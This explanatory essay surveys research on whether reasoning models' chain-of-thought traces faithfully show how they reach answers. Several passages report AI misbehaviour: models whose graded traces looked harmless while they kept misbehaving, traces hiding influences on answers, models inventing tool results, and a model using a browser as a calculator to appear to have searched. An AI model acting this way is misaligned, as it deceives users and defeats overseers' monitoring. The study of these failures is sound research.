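# Do reasoning models' displayed evidence searches reveal the real basis of their answers?

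## What would it mean for an answer to rest on a displayed search?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning, called a trace or chain of thought, before it answers. On a factual question the trace often looks like a search for evidence, in which the model recalls facts, tests intermediate claims (statements it offers as steps towards the answer), weighs candidate answers and sometimes consults documents. Readers tend to assume that the answer rests on what the search found. Developers rely on a similar assumption when they monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour, and so do many researchers. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

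Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. The trace gives the Danube's length as about 2,850 kilometres and the Rhine's as about 1,230, and the model answers yes. The basis of that answer is the information and computation that actually led the model to it. The two lengths may be that basis, or the model may have written them down on its way to an answer it would have given anyway.

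### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the process as a function $M$ that runs again and again on a growing text. The text starts as the user's question, $S_0$. On each run the function takes in everything so far and puts out one more token, which joins the end:

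$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

(The sign $\oplus$ means "append".) When the model answers the question about the Danube, the input to $M$ contains the question and both lengths. The lengths can therefore influence the answer, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that they do.

Each run does a limited amount of computation and passes on only its token. In practice, models store some internal results to save time, but only ones they would otherwise recompute from the same text. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word in each interval. That person can still solve a long problem by leaving partial results on the board, but the board doesn't have to show the mental arithmetic behind each result, and an outsider may misread the notation. The model can also have an answer it hasn't written anywhere, because whatever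 it can work out from the question alone, it can work out again on every run.

Training does little to tie the text to the computation. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method for one early reasoning model, R1-Zero. The developers sampled 16 outputs for each question, every output being a trace and an answer, and gave rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The algorithm then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

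$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. If 12 of the 16 outputs name the Danube, four name the Rhine, and only the correct answer, the Danube, earns a point, then each of the 12 gets about 0.6 and each of the four about −1.7. The 12 get equal credit whether or not the river lengths they list affected the answer. Training still shapes the trace indirectly, since writing that helps the model reach correct answers tends to become more common. But a trace can help without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

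For the final R1 model, the developers added a reward for keeping the trace in one language and a safety score that covered both the trace and the answer. Neither compares the trace with the model's computation, and a grader given only text could not do so. Grading traces can also make them misleading. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models graded this way learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders accidentally had access to traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

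### Three roles for the same text

The Danube trace could have come about in at least three ways. The model may have had no answer until it recalled both lengths, and then based its answer on them. It may have had "yes" from the start and used the lengths as a check, so that it would have changed its answer if the Rhine had come out longer. Or the lengths may have made no difference, and the model would have said yes whatever it had written. The displayed text is the same in all three cases, which differ only in what would have happened under other conditions, and telling them apart takes two interventions.

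| Role of the lengths | If the model answers without recalling them | If it recalls them the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| They produced the answer | The answer becomes unreliable | The answer changes |
| They checked the answer | The answer stays | The answer changes |
| They made no difference | The answer stays | The answer stays |

Reversing the lengths is not enough by itself to tell whether the model used them to produce its answer or to check it. Leaving them out does not distinguish using them as a check from not using them at all. Experiments that edit traces use versions of both tests, but these experiments have complications of their own.

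Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two causal paths to an answer. One runs from the prompt through the trace, and the other runs directly from the prompt. A language model has both available because it takes in the question as well as the trace when it writes the answer. If the lengths produced the answer, it came through the trace, and if they had no effect, it came directly from the prompt. Checking uses both paths, since the model gets an answer directly from the prompt and can then reject it because of the trace.

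The same paper defines three properties of a trace. A trace is sufficient if it alone leaves little doubt about the answer, complete if also knowing the prompt would barely improve a reader's prediction, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. The Danube trace is sufficient in all three histories, since anyone who reads the two lengths can predict the "yes". Only necessity concerns what the model did with those lengths, and nobody can establish it by reading the trace.

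Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use "necessary" in a second sense, for cases where the model could not have given the answer without a trace. River lengths that merely check an answer are necessary in the first sense but not the second. The second sense matters because it depends on how hard the task is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model cannot complete without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write it out. A long calculation may exceed what one run of the function can do, in which case the trace must contribute to the answer. Comparing two famous rivers probably does not, so the trace could produce the answer, check it or have no effect on it.

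The path a model uses can vary from task to task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguished four causal structures. In a chain, the instruction shapes the trace, and the trace alone determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction shapes both, and the trace only explains an answer that the model reached separately. In full connection, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the trace. In isolation, neither the trace nor the wording of the instruction affects the answer, which comes straight from the question or from chance. A model that had memorised which river is longer would fit this last structure. In their tests, GPT-3.5-turbo followed a chain on school word problems, a common cause on long addition and full connection on multiplication.

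Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the method to reasoning models and placed DeepSeek-R1 in the chain category on five of six tasks. They credit reinforcement learning on checkable answers. When they divided R1's output into the long trace and the shorter worked solution after it, though, the effect came from the solution. Putting random content into the trace made no significant difference on any task. But they held the solution fixed during that test, so the trace could not affect the answer by changing the solution, which is the most obvious way it could matter. The result leaves open how much R1's answers depend on its trace.

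### Causing the answer and reporting the computation

Whether the trace causes the answer is a different question from whether it reports the computation behind the answer, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Fu and colleagues hold that a model working in a causal chain gives faithful output. Barez and colleagues argue that a causal trace can still be unfaithful, because the model may have relied on steps it never stated.

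Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument, as an example from Levy and colleagues shows. A simple program computes the sixth Catalan number (the Catalan numbers turn up in counting problems) by writing out the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs every earlier number to get 42, but the list does not explain how it got there because the rule for combining the numbers is missing. A variant of the program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads, and then even the numbers would be misleading. This thought experiment proves that a result can depend on text that explains it poorly. It cannot justify treating traces in general as unfaithful, as Levy and colleagues go on to do.

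Bürger and colleagues found real cases in language models. They gave models a hard diagnostic task and selected correct answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers, but the traces almost never mentioned it.

Conversely, a trace can be accurate without affecting the answer. The model might retrieve both river lengths internally, compare them and settle on "yes" before it writes a word, and only then write the two lengths. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a trace engages the same internal concepts as the model's direct answer, then suppressed the shared concepts to see how far the probability of the answer fell. The two kinds of measure diverged, so overlap between a trace and the model's internal concepts does not establish that those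 concepts drive the answer.

### Faithful, plausible, and sound

The usual terms for the reporting question come from work on explaining language software in general. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. A faithful trace therefore accurately represents the basis of the answer. The Danube trace is very plausible, but its plausibility is not evidence of whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that readers will confuse the two. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

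They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality at all. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The tests should not rely on correct answers either, since a faithful account of a mistake will look wrong. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the computation loses something, so every such explanation would fail a strict standard. It is more useful to ask how faithful a model's explanations are on a given task or range of inputs. For example, a model might compare lengths when the rivers are obscure and answer from memory when they are the Danube and the Rhine.

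Barez and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which a trace must be sound, causal and complete. Soundness requires the steps to follow correct standards of reasoning. Causality requires the conclusion to depend on them, so if reversing a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant. Completeness requires the trace to disclose all the relevant causes, though not every detail of the internal computation. In the Danube example, soundness means comparing the lengths correctly, and causality means that a longer Rhine would have changed the answer. The trace would fail on completeness if the answer also depended on something it left out, such as a remark in the prompt that the user had always thought the Danube longer. Hint tests check whether models disclose such influences by planting a cue and looking for it in the trace.

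Soundness is a questionable item on this list. If a model reasons badly and its trace records that reasoning exactly, the trace is unsound but faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Barez and colleagues nearly concede this when they remark that a flawed trace might reflect the model's actual strategy. Their causality condition also requires something that an accurate report can lack, as the example of the model that compares the rivers before writing shows. The three conditions better describe what one would want from a trace before relying on it than what makes a trace true to the model.

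### Having a reason and believing for that reason

The first of the two questions concerns what philosophers call the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Someone can have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it on other grounds. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes a client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated and correct argument for the client's innocence, but continues to hold the belief only because of faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because the argument was no part of why the lawyer held the belief.

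An idle search is like the lawyer's argument. The two lengths give a reader good grounds for accepting that the Danube is longer, whether or not the model relied on them, and the reader can check them in an atlas. But an idle search doesn't help the reader predict how the model will handle the next pair of rivers.

Saying that a model has "beliefs" need not imply that it has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a broader category that includes anything representing the world as being a certain way, even a thermostat's reading of the temperature. He also distinguishes stored states, which a neural network encodes in its weights (the numbers set during training), from active ones, which it encodes in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The weights may store the lengths of both rivers and, separately,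 the fact that the Danube is longer. Both the lengths and the comparison would be part of the model's parametric knowledge. A trace that displays the lengths does not show which of these facts became active and led to the answer.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the basing relation to language models and concludes that it is absent. When a model recommended ways to speed up compiled programs, only 41% of its explanations matched what happened in the machine, while its recommendations succeeded far more often. The explanations were therefore often wrong, but the recommendations may still have been based on them, since people often act successfully on false theories.

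On the most common philosophical view, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, either by creating the belief or by sustaining it now. If the recalled lengths produced the model's answer, they are the first kind of cause. Checking an answer against the lengths is closer to the dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would be disposed to revise the belief on losing the reason (Bondy, 2017, *Epistemic basing relation*). The fit is imperfect, because a model might drop its answer if it found that the Rhine was longer, but keep it if it could not recall any lengths.

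The search must also cause the answer in the right way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her caused the belief but gave him no reason for it. Similarly, if a model tended to pick whichever river its trace mentioned first, the trace would cause the answer, but the river lengths in it would have no effect.

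The lack of a visible effect also does not prove that a reason played no part. The encyclopedia gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. Similarly, a person can base a belief on two good reasons when either would be enough. A model might use both the recalled lengths and a memorised comparison, in which case removing the lengths would not change its answer. Barez and colleagues report a similar test, in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was removed from its trace. The test shows only that the model could answer without the step, though they conclude that the model was not relying on it.

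## What do reasoning models do when they look for evidence?

Several groups have sorted the contents of traces, some by hand and some with the help of another language model. Their lists differ, but a few moves recur. The examples below come from two of these works. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) prints and annotates traces by R1. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects expressions of doubt from smaller models trained on R1's output.

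| Move | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | The parts of the problem, or what it has to find | "The problem mentions two types of fibers: blue and white." |
| Recalling a fact | A fact or rule that the prompt did not supply | "the number of distinct seating arrangements is (n-1)!" |
| Listing candidates | Rival answers or readings, side by side | "this seems different from the previous answer of 720. Which is correct?" |
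| Testing a claim | A worked case or a repeated calculation | "Wait, let's take an example." |
| Voicing doubt | A question about its own last step | "Wait, is that correct?" |
| Backtracking | A decision to drop a line of thought | "Wait, perhaps not." |

Simple factual questions offer little to break into parts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found few step-by-step derivations in reasoning traces on such questions. The models tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a planned search. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal, it listed the first ten kings.

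### One long attempt, then many second looks

R1 makes these moves in a fairly regular order, according to Marjanović and colleagues. The model first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer, a stage they call the bloom cycle. In the reconstruction cycles that follow, it reconsiders an assumption behind that answer, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it writes that it is confident ("I think I'm confident now") and answers.

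To check the scheme, the researchers had GPT-4o label 400 traces and inspected the labels themselves. The traces were split equally among maths problems, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. Restating the problem and giving the answer took about the same space in all four tasks, which differed mainly in how long R1 spent on reconstruction.

Much of that reconstruction goes over old ground. One puzzle says that a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and asks for the total. R1 reached 3 in its bloom cycle. It then wondered whether "half that much" might refer to something else, reread the sentence, decided that it didn't, and raised the same possibility again. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. They measured it by counting repeated five-word sequences and by a score for variety of vocabulary:

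$$H_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the trace and $p(w)$ is the fraction of those words that are $w$. The score ranges from 0, for a trace that repeats a single word throughout, to 1, for a trace that never repeats a word. Traces for harder maths problems had more repetition and less variety.

In other cycles, R1 tries a new approach, which it either follows to the end (a "rebloom") or starts and then drops. When asked how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them must sit together, it first got 720, which is correct. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, returned to 240 in the thirteenth cycle, abandoned a formula in the eighteenth and got 480 in the twentieth. By then it had three candidate answers, and the two it had added since the first were both wrong.

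It is unclear how far this pattern extends to other models. Marjanović and colleagues found similar traces from Alibaba's open model Qwen3, but a very different pattern in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. R1's developers also filtered the example traces they trained it on, and human annotators corrected some of them, which may partly explain why R1's phrasing sounds like a careful person's.

### Models compared with people thinking aloud

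Marjanović and colleagues doubt that R1's rechecking is what psychologists call monitoring, in which people track their confidence and change their approach when it drops. R1 keeps re-examining points it has just declared settled. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, also supports this doubt. It compared 171,485 traces from 17 models with 54 recordings of 18 people thinking aloud while solving problems. The participants could search the web if they said their search terms aloud.

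The coding scheme has 28 elements in four groups. The first covers properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence. The second covers control over one's own reasoning, such as recognising a gap in knowledge or choosing a strategy. The third covers ways to organise knowledge, such as by hierarchy, cause or time, and the fourth covers operations such as verification, decomposition and backtracking. GPT-4.1 marked the passages where each element appeared, using instructions that the researchers had refined against human annotations. The researchers then turned each trace into a graph that records whether one element contains, follows or coincides with another.

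People nested one element inside another more often than models did, reasoned more with abstract concepts and monitored their progress more closely. Models mostly worked forward from known facts, step by step, and corrected themselves less. The gap was widest on problems without a clear goal or method, such as dilemmas, where models fell back on a few rigid strategies even though using a wider variety of elements was associated with success. Prompting models to follow the structure of successful traces improved their performance by up to 60% on complex problems, so they were capable of moves they didn't make unprompted.

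The finding that models do little self-correction can be reconciled with R1's constant reconsideration if most of that reconsideration repeats an earlier check without changing the approach, which is what rumination means. But the human data in the comparison are limited, and Kargupta and colleagues themselves describe them as a set of qualitative reference points. Some of the model data isn't raw reasoning either, because 18,000 traces on image problems come from a curated dataset, parts of which other models had polished. An annotator that has only the text can also recognise a passage that looks like verification but can't tell whether the model would have acted on a failed check.

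### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

Labels also don't measure how good a search was. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, measured this with a game that records every choice. A player faces four buttons that light up red or green when pressed. One is red 90% of the time, and the other three are red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing how many there will be, and up to three buttons may be unavailable in any round. The player then names the biased button. Only this final choice counts, so the only purpose of the presses is to gather evidence.

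For any set of results, Bayes' rule gives the best conclusion. Each button starts with a probability of one in four of being the biased one. After a press, the rule multiplies each button's probability by the likelihood $L_t(k)$ of the observed colour if button $k$ were the biased one, then rescales:

$$p_t(k) = \frac{p_{t-1}(k)\,L_t(k)}{\sum_j p_{t-1}(j)\,L_t(j)}$$

If button A lights up red, the likelihood is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for each of the others, so A's probability rises from 25% to 37.5%. A second red from A raises it to about 52%. The best final answer is the button with the highest probability. The best button to press is harder to calculate exactly, so the researchers trained a separate program by reinforcement learning and treated its choices as nearly optimal.

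These two references separate a player's errors in reading evidence from its errors in gathering it. Suppose a model names the right button in 50% of games, Bayes' rule applied to the same presses would have been right in 60%, and the trained program combined with Bayes' rule is right in 70%. The model then loses 10 percentage points by misreading its evidence and another 10 by gathering poor evidence.

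People averaged about 61%, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Guessing would give 25%. Longer reasoning improved models' scores mostly by greatly reducing the points they lost by misreading evidence. It helped only modestly with choosing which buttons to press. The best reasoning models matched and sometimes beat people at drawing conclusions, but the top quarter of people were still much better at choosing buttons. Only the reasoning models did better in longer games, which suggests that the others largely failed to use the extra evidence.

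The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may press more wisely. The game also supplies evidence from outside the model's weights, so playing it is more like deciding which document to open next than like recalling the length of the Danube. If the result carries over to choosing documents, a long and careful trace is better evidence that the model weighed the information it had than that it looked in the right places.

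### What voicing doubt could add

When a model searches only its own memory, no outside result arrives to correct it. Kim and colleagues propose that voicing doubt partly makes up for this. They measure the model's uncertainty about the answer $Y$, given the text so far $s_t$, as the entropy $H(Y \mid s_t)$. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and high when many remain likely. The information gained at a step is the fall in entropy:

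$$\Delta_t = H(Y \mid s_{t-1}) - H(Y \mid s_t)$$

A reasoning model's calculations and deductions add information about the answer as long as its approach is sound. After an unnoticed mistake, further steps can look sensible without bringing the model closer to the answer, because no contradiction appears to prompt a correction. The model can write "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" even when no error is visible. On this account, the sentence puts the model's internal uncertainty into the text, where later steps can act on it.

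A proof accompanies the proposal. Suppose that whenever entropy exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the model voices doubt with probability at least $\rho$, and that each such remark lowers entropy by at least $\delta$. If entropy starts at $H_0$, the expected number of steps until it reaches the threshold is at most

$$\frac{H_0-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

The proof assumes that doubt is always informative, which is the point in dispute. Low entropy also means only that the answer has settled, possibly on a wrong one. Kim and colleagues also claim that doubt cannot influence later text until the model writes it down. That is too strong, since a model can arrive at the same doubt again on its next run.

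The experiments are better support. The researchers took failed attempts at maths problems by two models without reasoning training and cut each attempt short at one of four points. They then added a brief expression of doubt and let the model continue, and about 15% of the attempts reached the right answer. When they cut attempts at the 90% mark and added nothing, almost none did. However, all these attempts were already wrong, so the doubt was always justified. When reasoning models corrected themselves unprompted, out of doubt alone and with no visible error, the reasoning they corrected was wrong only 24.4% of the time. The experiment doesn't measure how often the same words would lead a model away from a correct answer.

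Kim and colleagues retrained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct traces, which it had written under an instruction not to express doubt. Its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80% to 43%. However, the traces came only from problems it could solve without voicing doubt, so the retraining may also have taught it to put less work into hard problems. The word "Wait" does not reliably mark useful doubt either. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that the word was only weakly related to better results and that apparent reflection often turned into repetition. Testing whether such words accompany a real change in the model's internal state requires studying its activations.

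### Searches that never ran

Reasoning models sometimes plan searches they can't carry out. Gekhman and colleagues switched off web search for their tests, yet the traces often contained plans to search. These plans aren't false reports, since the model doesn't claim to have found anything.

Other models report results that they never obtained. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models, most of them older and without reasoning training, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of traces that reported a tool's results although no tool had run ranged from 0 to 42.5% across models, and these figures are lower bounds. Gurram attributes this largely to the test software, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same turn, then ended the episode without running the request. A model that answered in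 that turn had to invent the result. The rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model, and stricter software would probably lower them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) links stronger reasoning itself to more hallucinated tool use, in tests that offer a model either no tool or only an irrelevant one.

Released products have had related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Because the browser did run, a record of only whether the model had used it would have looked normal. OpenAI also checks for lying about tools when it tests models on past user traffic.

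People who read only the text can easily miss an invented search that a log of tool calls would reveal. Three annotators judged 100 of Gurram's traces against descriptions of the tasks. Gurram's program that recomputed what the tools should have returned could check 85 of these, and its results differed from the annotators' majority judgment on 18. In eight of those 18, the model had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators had accepted it.

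When a model recalls a fact from memory, it leaves no log of doing so. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, it wrongly answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search that it could not run, and gave the correct year, 2018. The trace contained no evidence about Pennington that could explain the better answer.

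## Does recalling facts in the trace help the model answer?

The Pennington question is one of two worked examples from a larger set of experiments. Gekhman and colleagues wanted to know whether writing a trace helps a model recall single facts, and if so, why. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three models in which reasoning can be turned on or off. Each model's weights are the same in both settings, so its parametric knowledge is too.

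The models answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions without access to documents. One set, SimpleQA-Verified, contains varied questions, about 90% of which depend on a single fact. The questions in the other set, EntityQuestions, are generated from templates. The researchers kept only the four templates for questions about the author of a work, the maker of a product, a musician's label or a person's spouse, because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess.

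### Reaching facts that the model already stores

A model that answers the same question repeatedly will often give different answers, so one attempt reveals little about what it can recall. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question in each setting and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

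$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model answers a question ten times and is right twice, its pass@1 is 0.2. The chance of drawing two wrong answers is 8/10 × 7/9, or 0.62, so its pass@2 is 0.38. Its pass@5 is 0.78.

Reasoning could improve accuracy by making the model more likely to give correct answers that it already gives sometimes. In that case, pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, should converge with reasoning on and off as $k$ grows. If reasoning brings out correct answers that the model otherwise almost never gives, the gap should persist. It persisted for all three models on both question sets, and it often widened. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k.

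To compare models, the researchers averaged the relative improvement over all values of $k$ up to 100, giving more weight to the larger ones:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\dfrac{a_k}{b_k} - 1\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Here $a_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on, and $b_k$ is pass@k with reasoning off. Less capable models had a higher $\Omega$, which suggests that they had more knowledge they couldn't reach directly. Reasoning did not help measurably more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones. The estimate for the multi-step questions is rough because there were few of them, but it gives no sign that the trace helped mainly by splitting questions into parts.

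A model can raise its pass@k score just by guessing more widely. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and found instead that models trained to reason became more consistent when they used a trace, giving a higher proportion of correct answers to the same question.

Their study separates facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but can't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if, without reasoning, it can usually supply the fact when given the passage that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact if it answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions, which cover two phrasings and two directions. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

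The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Between 10% and 20% of the facts were known only with reasoning. Among facts that a reasoning model encoded but couldn't recall directly, a trace recovered 40–65%. Among facts it did not encode, a trace recovered at most about 20%. This is consistent with traces mostly helping models find facts they have stored. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least visited pages and by 11.3 for facts from the most visited.

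A model may often be able to produce a fact without reasoning even when the fact is classed as "known only with reasoning". This is because a model that answers three of the four questions perfectly but makes mistakes on the fourth does not count as knowing the fact. The pass@k results are better evidence that some answers are almost out of reach without a trace. Because Calderon and colleagues compared whole traces with no trace, their results don't show which part of the trace helps.

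### Extra computation without content

A trace might help simply because it is long. A language model runs a fixed number of processing steps, called layers, at each position in a text, and later positions can use the results from earlier ones. More text between the question and the answer therefore lets the model do more computation before it answers, whatever the words mean.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in their controlled experiments. They replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer.

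| Before answering, the model has | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out a few questions (25 from the first set and 39 from the second), so the comparison is approximate. Even so, the meaningless text seems to provide most of the improvement when the model answers only once. Gekhman and colleagues credit recalled facts with most of the benefit of reasoning, but they measure that benefit by pass@k across all k up to 100. The content of the trace may matter most for correct answers the model rarely gives.

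The model might also do better with reasoning on for a reason unrelated to length, such as having seen more training examples in that mode. To check, the researchers kept reasoning on but used "Let me think." only once. The model did consistently better with the longer, repeated version, so length itself helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, performance improved only until the meaningless text reached about 2,000 tokens, and it declined from about 4,000 onwards. The meaningless text did not match a real trace on $\Omega$ at any length.

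On the Pennington question, the model got the year right after a trace that held no useful facts. It also answered correctly after "Let me think." repeated to a similar length, but incorrectly after a single "Let me think." The case illustrates how a trace can help without containing anything useful to a reader, but one question can't establish the effect because a model's answers vary from sample to sample.

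Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra tokens as a way to get around the limited depth of a single run. This is true when the model writes the trace itself, because each new token can carry a result into the next run. A fixed string doesn't carry results forward this way, so it lets the model compute more in parallel but doesn't allow a longer sequence of dependent steps.

Earlier tests with meaningless text, usually called filler tokens, found no benefit. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots on eight multiple-choice tests. Accuracy did not rise on any of them and fell slightly on some. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. It also reports that filler can work as well as written reasoning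 on certain artificial tasks, though the small models it studied needed special training to use it.

More recent models can use filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) asked models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and made them answer without reasoning. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less.

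The researchers then examined the model's activations at the dots with the logit lens, a method that translates the activations at a position into the words they make most likely. When a question asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, the first number tended to appear early in the row of dots and the second later. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

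To find out whether the answer depended on this hidden work, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the model's stored results at 100 dots from the first question into its processing of the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. This shows that a model can recall a fact and use it without writing about it. However, DeepSeek V3 is not a reasoning model, so the result doesn't establish what Gemini does while it processes "Let me think."

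Some newer models can recall a lot without filler. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, ran an informal test of 24 prompts. To answer one of them, a model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts without reasoning tokens, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only as the furthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Astra's fell to 20% when the question identified the Danube only by reference to Einstein's birthplace. Developers may also be able to train models to recall facts directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to single-fact questions that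 the model must answer without a trace. The benefit that Gekhman and colleagues measured on models from 2025 may therefore be smaller in current models, at least for simple facts.

### Recalled facts with the answer taken out

Since meaningless text never did as well as a real trace on $\Omega$, Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the trace's content helped. They had a language model list the facts in each trace and remove any that only repeated the question. It then removed any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the reasoning model had given. This left a short list of related facts.

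The researchers supplied this list either in place of the trace, with reasoning on, or as extra context in the prompt, with reasoning off. Each version had a control with filler text of similar length, so that extra computation could not explain any difference. The controls repeated "Let me think." in the first version and "There is no factual information in the context." in the second.

In both versions, the facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text. With reasoning on, the much shorter list of facts did as well as the full trace on EntityQuestions. So on that set, the model didn't need the rest of the trace, including the plans and expressions of doubt, to get the full benefit.

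The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer for some other reason. For example, a list of an author's friends might include the name of the person the question asks for, and the model could pick it out. The researchers checked this with a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. With reasoning off, the remaining facts helped less than before but still clearly more than the meaningless text. Seeing the answer mentioned therefore explains only part of the effect.

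The researchers' second example asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and gave the correct answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement that named the tenth king and supplied the other facts with reasoning off, and the model again answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The first nine names seem to have helped the model recall the tenth, much as reciting the alphabet helps someone remember which letter comes after Q.

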